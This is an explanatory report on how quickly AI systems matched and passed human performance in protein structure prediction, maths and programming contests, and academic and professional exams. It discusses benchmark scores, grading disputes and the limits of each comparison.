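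One of AlphaFold 2's two larger changes was end-to-end training. The earlier system trained its networks to predict distances, then used a separate procedure to build the structure from them. AlphaFold 2 went from sequence to atomic coordinates in one network, so training could adjust every part of it to improve the final structure.

The other change was to replace convolutions with attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network learn which parts of its input to weigh most heavily. Lupas and colleagues describe a cycle in which the network gives more weight to some of the related sequences, forms a first map of distances, and uses that map to select which sequences to emphasize next. This helped it get more information from a small number of related sequences.

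When AlphaFold 2 was still identified only by an anonymous group number, an assessor remarked that its makers had either come close to solving the problem or cheated. One target provided an unusually good check on the results because its structure was still unknown and could not have been copied. Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data for the protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure. AlphaFold 2's model scored about 80 and allowed the laboratory to solve the structure. The next best models scored about 55 and were poor starting points for solving it.

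### What could "human level" mean?

One possible human benchmark is the expert who adjusts predictions by hand. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods with human input did better than automatic servers for much of CASP's history. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) found that the servers were already catching up in the 2006 round. By 2018 human input appeared to be rare, and in 2024 the highest-scoring entrant on single proteins was a server that used AlphaFold.

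This is the nearest thing to a crossing in CASP's records, but it compares people using programs with programs alone, much as freestyle chess did. On the protein from Lupas's laboratory, 11 groups submitted a public server's structure, some with small changes. DeepMind did not enter AlphaFold 2 as a server either, so simply dividing entries into servers and other groups would put it on the human side.

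Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington, comes closer to an ordinary human skill. Players pull and twist a protein on the screen, and the game scores each shape by its estimated energy. In 2011 players modeled an enzyme from a monkey virus well enough to help specialists solve its crystal structure. Foldit has both novices and experts, so their results could in principle supply a human range, but it would not be a range of unaided skill because players rely on the computer's score and its automatic tools.

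Without computers, the best scientists worked out only the repeating parts of proteins. Linus Pauling deduced the shapes of these parts in the early 1950s from the geometry of chemical bonds, but the first complete structures were far more irregular than anyone had expected. Novices and experts alike would probably score close to random if they had to predict a protein's structure by hand from its sequence alone. If so, the unaided human range is narrow and at the bottom of the scale, and programs surpassed it in the 1990s.

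The task is also hard for general-purpose AI without reference data. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest models matched or beat specialised ones on most of the protein tests, but were clearly weak at predicting complete structures.

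The remaining candidate is laboratory measurement, and here the evidence is strong. In 2020 the best models for about two-thirds of the targets scored above 90. Some of the remaining disagreement between models and laboratory structures came from the laboratory structures. In seven targets where the best models were wrong in small regions, 64 of the 105 amino acids involved were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which can push a protein out of its natural shape. For another target, the best models fitted the raw measurements better than the laboratory's structure did.

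Later rounds also suggest that predictions have reached a ceiling. Scores on single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 was out by then. The abstract of *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors missed no target's overall fold in 2024. Large proteins are the main exception. Of the 21 targets whose best score was below 90, 18 came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids.

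In 2020, therefore, a machine method approached experimental accuracy rather than crossing a human range. Laboratories measure the protein itself, which is a different task from predicting its structure. Lupas and colleagues compare structural biologists to chess players, who had to get used to machines with abilities beyond human biology. But the chess champions played unaided, while the biologists were building rival programs. DeepMind beat them as a competing research team that had more expertise in deep learning, perhaps more computing power, and ideas that came partly from the CASP community.

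We can still measure how quickly scores approached the ceiling. On the hardest targets, they rose from around 20 in 1994 to about 85 in 2020, and roughly two-thirds of that gain came between 2016 and 2020.

### What remained hard

AlphaFold 2 predicts one fixed shape for one protein chain, but most proteins work by binding to other molecules, and many change shape as they do so. Predictions of complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved little in 2020 and very much in 2022, when groups applied AlphaFold's methods to them. In 2024 the median score for predicting which parts of the chains touch was about 0.8 out of 1, and a higher score is probably achievable. Researchers have since added almost two million predicted complexes to a public database, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

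Antibodies bound to the molecules they attack are the most difficult complexes to predict. The two molecules have no long shared history of matching mutations, so co-evolution can't be used to work out where they touch. Even the most successful group in 2024, which combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, did poorly on three of the eight complexes.

In 2024, deep learning was no better than traditional methods at predicting the structure of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, and both did very badly without a template. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main cause is a lack of training data, since laboratories released only 116 RNA-only structures that year. Miao (2026) reports in *RNA Puzzles* that recent programs still fail on overall shape, unusual pairings between RNA's building blocks, and physical realism.

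Predictions for flexible molecules were similarly weak. Ten targets in 2024 had more than one distinct shape. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one of those five had an accurate model of a shape not seen before. Predictions of how drug-like molecules sit in a protein were better. AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 Å, about the accuracy a chemist would want, so roughly half its predictions were good enough. Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were poor, and they did not improve when groups received the laboratory structures.

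The organisers focused the 2026 round on these weaknesses after seeing what CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) describes as a performance plateau. CASP (2026) advised laboratories in its call for targets that a protein AlphaFold 3 could model well was probably too easy. Average scores from 2026 will therefore be hard to compare with earlier ones.

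The first reported results appear in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Xinhua news report. 毛 and 杨 (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects the best of their models. The news came from the supercomputing centre itself and included no accuracy figures, so it is not yet clear whether predictions for antibody complexes have come closer to laboratory accuracy.

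## How fast did AI climb in mathematics and programming contests?

In mathematics and programming contests, unlike in protein structure prediction, many people attempt the same problems as the machines, and organisers publish the rankings. In both subjects, AI took four to five years to rise from the level of an ordinary student or contestant to the top of the rankings. It got there in mid-2026, when two Chinese companies claimed full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and an OpenAI system beat twelve of the world's best competitive programmers in Tokyo.

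The programming result is better evidence of superhuman skill than the IMO result. The machine won the programming final, which had no age limit, by a wide margin. IMO contestants are all under 20, and a machine with full marks can only tie with the best of them.

### From 7% to saturation on MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Each problem has a single final answer, such as 2/3, so a program can mark it. The models of the time, versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, got between 3.0% and 6.9% right. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that a model would have needed about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to reach 40%, more than 10^23 times as many as GPT-3 had. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore concluded that large gains would probably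 require new algorithms.

Six university students also tried 20 of the problems, with an hour and no calculators. A doctoral student in computer science who did not like mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. The others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18, and one of the two who scored 18 (90%) had won three IMO gold medals. With so few problems, a score of 18 is compatible with a true success rate from 68% to 99%. The medallist's two mistakes were arithmetic errors, so the baseline measures speed and care as well as mathematical skill.

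Google's Minerva reached about 50% on MATH in June 2022. It had only three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but Google had trained it further on mathematical text and took the most common answer from many attempts. OpenAI reported about 95% for o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Models passed the weakest of the six students in about 15 months and the medallist in three and a half years. By then scores were close to the maximum, and 95% was not enough to tell whether a model was better than a medallist given more time.

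### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The IMO is harder because contestants must write complete proofs. They attempt six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. About 8% win gold medals (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Gold threshold | Who graded the proofs |
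|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | 29 | Leading mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | 35 | Former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) and dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | 29 | IMO organisers, by Xiaohongshu's account |
| 2026 | Nemotron system (Nvidia) | 30 | 29 | IMO graders |
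| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 | 29 | AI agents, according to one newspaper |

AlphaProof, one of the 2024 systems, works in a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Margondai and colleagues note that human experts had to translate the problems into it. The systems then ran for days instead of hours. They solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of gold, a level that 58 contestants reached that year, according to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI matches top students in solving math olympiad problems*.

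A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In a statement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI said its model had the same two sessions as the contestants and no tools or internet access. Dawn (2025) reported that the IMO's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI instead had former medallists grade its proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

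Official grading matters because the organisers decide before the exam how many points each kind of partial progress earns, as the IMO coordinator Chen (2025) explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. In a Lean community discussion (2025), Joseph Myers pointed out that these marking schemes are not public, so outsiders cannot mark exactly as the IMO does. This probably made little difference to OpenAI's score. Its model solved the same five problems as Google's, the company published the proofs, and a complete proof earns seven points under any scheme.

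Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes a more serious objection to the 2025 results. On a difficulty scale devised by Chen, who coaches the American team, the five problems that the models solved rated between 5 and 25. The sixth, which neither model solved, rated 50. But in 2024 AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40, and Gemini Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in May 2025, two months before the olympiad. The rise from 28 to 35 points is therefore little evidence that AI could solve harder problems than before. The gain was in reliability, since each model submitted one proof per problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved. The models were also well ahead of anything the public could use. Gadgil (2025), in *AI for Mathematics*, cites an independent test in which the best publicly available model scored 31% on the same problems, below the bronze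 threshold.

### Who graded the perfect scores of 2026?

Only 7 of the 666 contestants at the 2026 IMO got full marks. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported that Huawei and Xiaohongshu each said their systems also did. Companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the IMO's organisers graded its proofs. Jurnalul (2026) presents it as fact that both systems were officially graded, but neither report quotes the IMO confirming the scores. The IMO's president had confirmed Google's score in 2025.

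The other perfect scores have weaker support. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems and reported 42 points for each. Jurnalul, citing unnamed analysts, reports that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares the 30 points that Nvidia's official entry received from the IMO's graders with the marks of two groups of AI verifiers. Both groups gave it about 32. They agreed with the official graders on four problems but were too generous on Problems 3 and 6, where each proof had earned only one point. Even a two-point error can give an incomplete set of proofs a perfect score.

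The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate test with stricter marking, in which a proof earned seven points if it was complete and none if it left out any essential step. AI models audited the proofs, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Of five models, only Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems both in its developer's own agent software and in AutoFyn's. GPT-5.6 Sol fell at least two points short in OpenAI's software. This need not contradict Das, who may have reported on a different OpenAI model. In the AutoFyn test, the weaker models did not solve Problem 3, one of the two that Nvidia's system also failed to solve, in any of their 18 runs.

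Formal proofs avoid the marking problem because a computer checks them. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that its system solved formalised versions of all six problems after the contest. Together, these results make it very likely that at least one AI system could match the best contestants by the summer of 2026.

Models had still not mastered olympiad mathematics in general. *MathNet* (April 2026) collected more than 30,000 olympiad problems from 47 countries in 17 languages, some with diagrams. It reported scores of 78.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.3% for GPT-5.

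### Ratings and finals in programming

In a programming contest, a site runs each submitted program on hidden test cases, with limits on time and memory. In early 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median contestant on one such site, Codeforces. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, reached the 85th percentile. Both generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem and submitted the ten that looked most promising.

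OpenAI published Codeforces ratings for its own models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). These ratings work much like Elo ratings, but the numbers are not comparable with chess ratings.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi (o1 with more training on programming) | 1807 | 93rd |
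| o1-ioi with hand-designed selection of answers | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

GPT-4o, a general model released in May 2024, did worse in programming contests than AlphaCode had two years earlier, probably because it made far fewer attempts. Within nine months of GPT-4o's release, OpenAI had a model, o3, that would have ranked among the 200 best active contestants. The best people were still clearly ahead of o3 and solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

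These ratings are estimates from simulated contests. OpenAI used 12 contests held after the models' training data ended and calculated the rating that best explained where each model would have placed. Contestants get more points for faster answers, so OpenAI assigned o3 the median time of the people who solved each problem. o3's actual speed would have given it a higher rating.

Results from live contests show a similar climb. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO, and the ICPC World Finals are for university teams of three. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites the world's leading programmers to annual finals with two divisions. The algorithm division has problems with exact solutions, and the heuristic division ranks contestants by their score on an open-ended task.

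| Contest | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI: 213 of 600 points | 49th percentile; gold required about 360 |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | OpenAI: second | Lost to one of 12 people |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI: sixth | Behind five of 330 contestants, 98th percentile |
| ICPC finals, 2025 | OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems | Would have come first |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | OpenAI: first | Beat every finalist |
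| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI: 8,300 points | Best person scored 4,300 |
| IOI 2026 | Nvidia: 535.4 of 600 points | Best person scored 498.27 |

At the ICPC finals, GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last one on its ninth submission (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). Google's Gemini reached gold level and solved a problem that no university team solved (Breuer, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, 2025).

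The 2026 algorithm final was less one-sided during the contest. After two hours, OpenAI's system had failed several times at two of the five problems, which experienced contestants considered unusually hard even for AtCoder. It solved one after about three hours and the other near the end. Two of the five problems were not solved by any of the 12 human finalists. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company could not have solved most of the set six months earlier.

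In the heuristic division, the organisers chose a task meant to favour people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes 2025 winner Przemysław Dębiak's guess that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the machine's score. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the problems were new and the contest site did the scoring.

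Nvidia's IOI result is less official because the IOI did not supervise the run. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes running the company's system during the contest, before the problems became public. The system had the same time limit and 50 submissions per problem as the contestants, and no internet access. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* later reported a perfect score of 600 points on the same problems.

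### Training on answers a computer can check

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues found that models did worse on MATH when they wrote out their working before answering. Reasoning models do much better when they do so, because developers train them on the results of that working. They use reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat what it was rewarded for.

Ficek and colleagues describe a typical version. Their model writes 16 solutions to a programming problem, each with a long chain of reasoning. A computer runs the programs and gives a reward of 1 to those that pass every test and 0 to the rest. If four pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the reasoning in the successes more likely and the reasoning in the failures less likely. Nobody has to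 write a sample solution or grade the individual steps.

If all 16 attempts at a problem pass, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from it. A problem is therefore useful only if the model solves it sometimes but not always. When Moshkov and colleagues trained their olympiad model, they kept only the problems it solved in one, two or three of four attempts, which left 9,597.

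Contests suit this method because they supply thousands of problems whose solutions can be checked easily and reliably. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it by exact comparison (*USA*, 2026). Programs can be run on test cases, and a proof checker can verify AlphaProof's formal proofs. Proofs in ordinary language can't be checked in these ways, so Moshkov and colleagues had to use another AI model to judge them during training.

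The models also learned useful habits that nobody had programmed. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was simpler but slower and compared the two programs' outputs. OpenAI had written a far more elaborate checking procedure by hand for o1-ioi. On the 2024 IOI problems, o1-ioi scored 213 with that procedure, while o3 scored 395.64 without it.

It is harder to say how much of the climb came from reinforcement learning. Extra reinforcement learning on programming raised o1's Codeforces rating by 134 points, and the hand-designed selection of answers added another 407. The later rise to o3 was larger than either gain. OpenAI attributes it to more reinforcement learning but has not published enough about the two models to rule out other causes.

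Nvidia's results for a small model separate the gains from each step more clearly. Before this training, the model scored 130 of 600 points on the 2025 IOI problems with one attempt at each. Training on 1.2 million worked solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised the score to 280, and reinforcement learning added only 11 more points. Allowing up to 50 submissions per problem, with feedback on each, then raised it to 468, above the gold threshold. So once one developer has a strong reasoning model, others can get most of the benefit by training on that model's solutions. This may help explain why several companies reached gold level within about a year of one another.

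### Are the contests fair?

Critics have objected that models may have seen the test problems in training. This is a concern for MATH, whose problems had been on public websites for years, but much less so for live contests with new problems. OpenAI also searched its training data for the Codeforces problems and found no copies. New problems can still resemble old ones, and sometimes a supposedly unsolved problem turns out to have a published answer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a research problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for which GPT-5.2 Pro had produced a proof. The problem had already appeared in a Chinese olympiad selection test in 2012. But human contestants also study past problems, so familiarity with standard tricks is part of the skill being compared.

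Prompts could also give a model unfair help. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out that a few added words can make an olympiad problem much easier, and that mentioning the number 6 in the prompt for one 2025 problem would amount to cheating. Outsiders can check the proofs companies publish but not the prompts they keep private.

The number of attempts is a stronger objection, at least to the ratings. OpenAI generated 1,162 solutions to each Codeforces problem and used a learned scoring function to choose up to ten to submit. For one problem, only six of the 1,162 were correct, so ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first. For 11 of the 73 problems that o3 solved, ten random picks would probably have included no correct solution. The rating of 2724 therefore measures o3 combined with this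 selection method, and a user who asked for a single answer would have got weaker performance.

Choosing which programs to submit mattered even more at the 2024 IOI. Fifty random submissions per problem would have earned o1-ioi 156 points on average, its selection method earned 213, and 10,000 submissions would have earned 362, just above the gold threshold. The system had often generated a correct program but could not identify it. When a system obeys a contest's submission limit, its score already reflects this weakness. Human contestants also discard many ideas before they submit anything.

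Entrants use very different amounts of computing power, and a time limit means less for a system that can explore many approaches at once. For each olympiad problem, Nvidia's system began with 384 attempted proofs and had AI verifiers judge each one 16 times. If no proof passed every judgement, it revised the best ones in up to seven further rounds. The run used about 4,800 hours of processor time, equivalent to more than 500 graphics processors running throughout both sessions. But extra time helped the system little. All six of its submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes, and almost four hours of computing after the deadline improved only one of them, to an unofficial four points out of seven.

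Some comparisons put the AI at a disadvantage. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), the AI had one submission per IOI problem and no feedback, while the human contestants had seen partial results after each submission and kept their best. Because computing budgets were unequal, the dates in this section are for the best result at any price. They are probably earlier than the dates when AI could beat people at equal cost.

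The age of the opponents matters most in mathematics. Full marks at the IMO match the best school students, not the best mathematicians, and Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, observes that many top scorers went on to be competent but not outstanding in research. Results on university-level contest problems suggest that AI's ability extends beyond school mathematics. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* cites a system that proved 668 of 672 formalised problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, though these are past problems whose solutions have long been available. In programming, the AtCoder finals largely answer the objection about age.

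### How long the crossings took

The table places both climbs on the milestones used for chess.

| Milestone | Contest mathematics | Contest programming |
|---|---|---|
| First working program | By 2021, at 3 to 7% on MATH | By 2021, for short and simple programs |
| Beginner | By June 2022, above the weakest of six students | Before early 2022, when AlphaCode matched the median contestant |
| Typical adult | No measurement | No measurement |
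| Trained expert | July 2025, IMO gold level | Early 2025, o3's Codeforces rating |
| Best person | July 2026, full marks at the IMO, among contestants under 20 | Mid-2026, AtCoder finals |
| Reliably superhuman | Not shown | Mid-2026, with unequal computing budgets |

Counting from the first comparison with people, AI took about four years to cross the human range in mathematics and about four and a half in programming. Both figures are probably too short, because even a doctoral student in computer science who dislikes mathematics is not a beginner at it, and the median Codeforces contestant has usually had a good deal of practice. Nobody gave MATH to a sample of ordinary adults in 2021, and some of them might well have scored below 7%. Five years or slightly more is therefore a reasonable estimate for both.

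AI crossed the upper part of the range much faster. It took two years to go from a silver-medal score at the IMO to full marks, and two years to go from the middle of the IOI rankings to beating the best contestant. General-purpose models started later and covered more of the range in about the same time. GPT-4o was at the 11th percentile on Codeforces when it came out in May 2024. Just over two years later, a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with extra software that let it use more computing power, won the AtCoder algorithm final.

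## How quickly did language models pass academic and professional examinations?

Language models went from failing the United States bar examination to passing it within a few months. On the University of Tokyo's entrance examination, they went from failing to outscoring the top applicant in two years. Researchers had spent years building earlier, specialized AI systems for tests meant for schoolchildren. But passing an examination is a lower standard than winning a programming final, because many ordinary candidates pass every year.

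### The slow years

Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) began the Todai Robot project in 2011 to get an AI program into the University of Tokyo, known as Todai, by March 2022. In 2016 the program scored 525 out of 950 on a mock national entrance test, up from 511 a year earlier, according to NII's *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016).

Japanese schools often convert such scores into a deviation value. Fujitsu (2016), one of NII's partners, explains that the average candidate has a value of 50 and each standard deviation above the average adds 10. Todai Robot's 57.1 was therefore 0.71 standard deviations above average, which would put it in roughly the top quarter of candidates if scores follow a bell curve. But it earned only 55% of the marks, and *Impact of introducing "Informatics I" to the common university entrance examination* (2026) reports that students entering the University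 of Tokyo typically get 80% or more on the national test. The Japan Times (2016) reported in November that the team had given up its goal. Noriko Arai, a professor at NII, explained that AI was poor at questions requiring a broad grasp of meaning.

The program was already very good at some kinds of question. On a mock of the university's own mathematics paper for science applicants, it solved four of six problems without human help and scored 80 out of 120, while students averaged 30.8. It translated each problem into formulas and gave them to an algebra program. But on a long world history essay, it scored 3 out of 20, below the students' average of 4.6.

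Todai Robot was a collection of programs. Different teams worked on different subjects, and NII counted the best team's result in each. People had to rewrite the physics questions in a form the program could process. Between 2015 and 2016, scores rose by 20 points in physics and 15 in written English but fell by a total of 23 on the two mathematics papers of the national mock exam, so the overall score hardly changed. Univ Journal reports that a new technique later raised the English score on one test from 154 to 185.

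Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, took an easier examination, New York's science test for eighth-grade students, who are about 13 or 14. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports that Aristo scored 91.6% in 2019, compared with 59.3% for the best AI system of 2016. Aristo also scored above 83% on the equivalent questions for the final year of high school.

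These scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade examination. The results seem reliable for these questions. Aristo averaged 93.3% on three more recent eighth-grade examinations that its developers had not used. A version given only the answer options scored below 40%, so the wording of the options did not reveal most answers. When the researchers added four wrong options chosen to fool the program, its scores fell by about 10%.

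Aristo combined eight question-answering methods, and most of its success came from the two based on language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Both models had been trained on large amounts of general text before they were adapted to science questions. The earlier methods, which searched for matching sentences or reasoned over hand-designed forms of knowledge, did much worse.

### The Tokyo examination after 2023

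LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, has given ChatGPT the national test and the University of Tokyo's own entrance exam since 2024. The national scores below come from the Inquirer and cover the subjects that applicants to one of the university's humanities streams usually choose. The university results come from Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*.

| Year | National test | University of Tokyo |
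|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 66% | GPT-4 failed |
| 2025 | 91% | o1 passed |
| 2026 | 97% | GPT-5.2 beat the highest-scoring applicants |

In 2026 ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam for science, while the best successful applicant scored 453. In humanities it scored 452, and the best applicant scored 434. Teachers from a large cram school marked the written answers. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) also reports that ChatGPT's mathematics score for science applicants rose from 38 out of 120 in the previous test to full marks.

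Another cram school, Toshin, gave three models each paper as soon as the exam session ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. *2026 年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 all scored at least 80%, with Claude close to 90%. GPT-5.2 scored lowest, so the other two might well have beaten the best applicants too. However, Toshin's staff marked the answers against their own solutions, and Toshin's parent company sells AI teaching products.

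The models showed weaknesses in both tests. In LifePrompt's, ChatGPT scored only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history. In Toshin's, the models struggled to read diagrams and tended to summarise historical documents when the question asked for an explanation in a historian's terms. They still passed easily because high marks in other subjects made up for the marks they lost.

### The bar examination and its percentiles

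OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar examination with a score in the top 10% of candidates. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch less than four months earlier, had scored around the bottom 10%. On the Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 out of 200 on the written half.

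Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, provisionally accepted that total and asked which candidates GPT-4 had outscored. OpenAI had given no source for its percentile, but it most likely came from a chart of February 2019 Illinois exam results, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

Most people first take the bar examination in July, and many February candidates are retaking it after failing. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the examination and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and 282 on the July one. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups.

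| Comparison group | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because nobody publishes full results for these groups. Martínez assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, and estimated their spread from New York's pass rate. On this curve, about 62 of every 100 first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark. If we remove the 31 who failed, GPT-4 is ahead of 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%. The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is the figure for a score of 300.

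The right comparison group depends on the question. First-time candidates show how the model compares with people who have just finished law school, and those who passed show how it compares with new lawyers. Few if any questions call for a comparison with the February group. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test nevertheless reject the lower estimate.

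The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is large whichever of these groups is used for comparison. Among first-time candidates, the model's rank rose from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd. On Martínez's curve, the 2nd percentile corresponds to a score of about 215, so GPT-4 gained roughly 83 points, a fifth of the scale, and moved past 60% of the candidates. Candidates' scores are close together, so a moderate gain in points produces a much larger gain in percentile.

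Martínez also questioned the score for written work. The lawyers who marked it had no reported training as bar examiners and did not use the official marking guides. They compared GPT-4's answers with published examples of good ones, whose scores are unknown. But the pass doesn't depend much on their judgement. With 158 on the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 needed only 112 on the written half to reach 270, and about 96% of first-time candidates score at least that high.

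The multiple-choice score was easier to check. When Martínez repeated the original test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, almost exactly the reported figure. Changing the prompt made a larger difference. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when simply told to answer the question and 79.5% when given sample questions with worked answers. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

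### Medicine and graduate science

Language models reached the pass mark of the medical licensing examination slightly earlier. Yoshida (2026), in *生成 AI の性能*, dates the first such result on the American examination to February 2023, by GPT-3.5, and warns that the model could still get easy questions wrong. The same model fell far short of the pass mark on the bar examination. The written work can't fully explain this, since GPT-3.5 was only at the 6th percentile of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half as well.

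Reaching the pass mark does not show how a model compares with good doctors. By 2025 researchers had moved on to much harder material, such as the published diagnostic cases described earlier.

GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions described earlier, has no pass mark, so the natural milestone is the experts' score. Margondai and colleagues report that this score rises from 65% to 74% after discounting mistakes the experts recognised as their own. The higher figure is closer to what a careful expert could achieve. The best model scored 39% in late 2023, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

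By December 2024 OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.7%, above both expert figures. The comparison is not exact, because o3's score is for a subset of the questions called Diamond. An independent audit by Epoch AI found that most of the Diamond questions were valid.

### Why examinations can fall quickly

Examinations test a written syllabus, and much has been published about it. That text helped even before large language models. Clark and colleagues looked at 30 of Aristo's mistakes and found that its search had turned up no sentence supporting the right answer in 17 of them. It had found good support and still chosen wrongly in only four. A model trained on much more text has more of the necessary facts available. Martínez compares this to letting GPT-4 take a closed-book examination with the book open.

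GPT-4 also did better when answers were short. Compared with people who passed the bar exam, it was at the 69th percentile on multiple choice but only the 15th on written work. OpenAI's own results show a similar weakness on other exams. On an American school exam in English literature, GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, no higher than GPT-3.5.

The pass mark is also usually far below full marks, so a model can leave many questions unanswered and still pass. New York's education department counts 65% as meeting the standard in eighth-grade science, and most states that use the bar examination require about 270 out of 400. At the University of Tokyo, the lowest score among candidates admitted in 2025 ranged from about 313 to 369 out of 550, depending on the stream, according to the university's *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績*.

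All of this was also true in 2011, so it cannot explain why Todai Robot failed and ChatGPT succeeded. The important difference seems to be that one language model could learn every subject from text, whereas NII's teams had to build a program for each subject, and improving the physics program didn't improve the English one.

### Does a pass predict professional work?

For people, an examination result is useful partly because it predicts abilities the examination does not test. Someone who passes the bar can normally interview a client and notice when a document is missing. A machine that gets the same score in a different way may have none of these abilities. Todai Robot could not have followed a university lecture, but its 2016 results gave it at least an 80% chance of admission to some course at 512 of Japan's 584 private universities.

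Martínez adds that the Uniform Bar Examination tests general law, not the law of any one state, and that answering multiple-choice questions is not part of a lawyer's job. Satoshi Kurihara, who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that it was as natural for AI to score highly on examinations as for a calculator to do arithmetic quickly.

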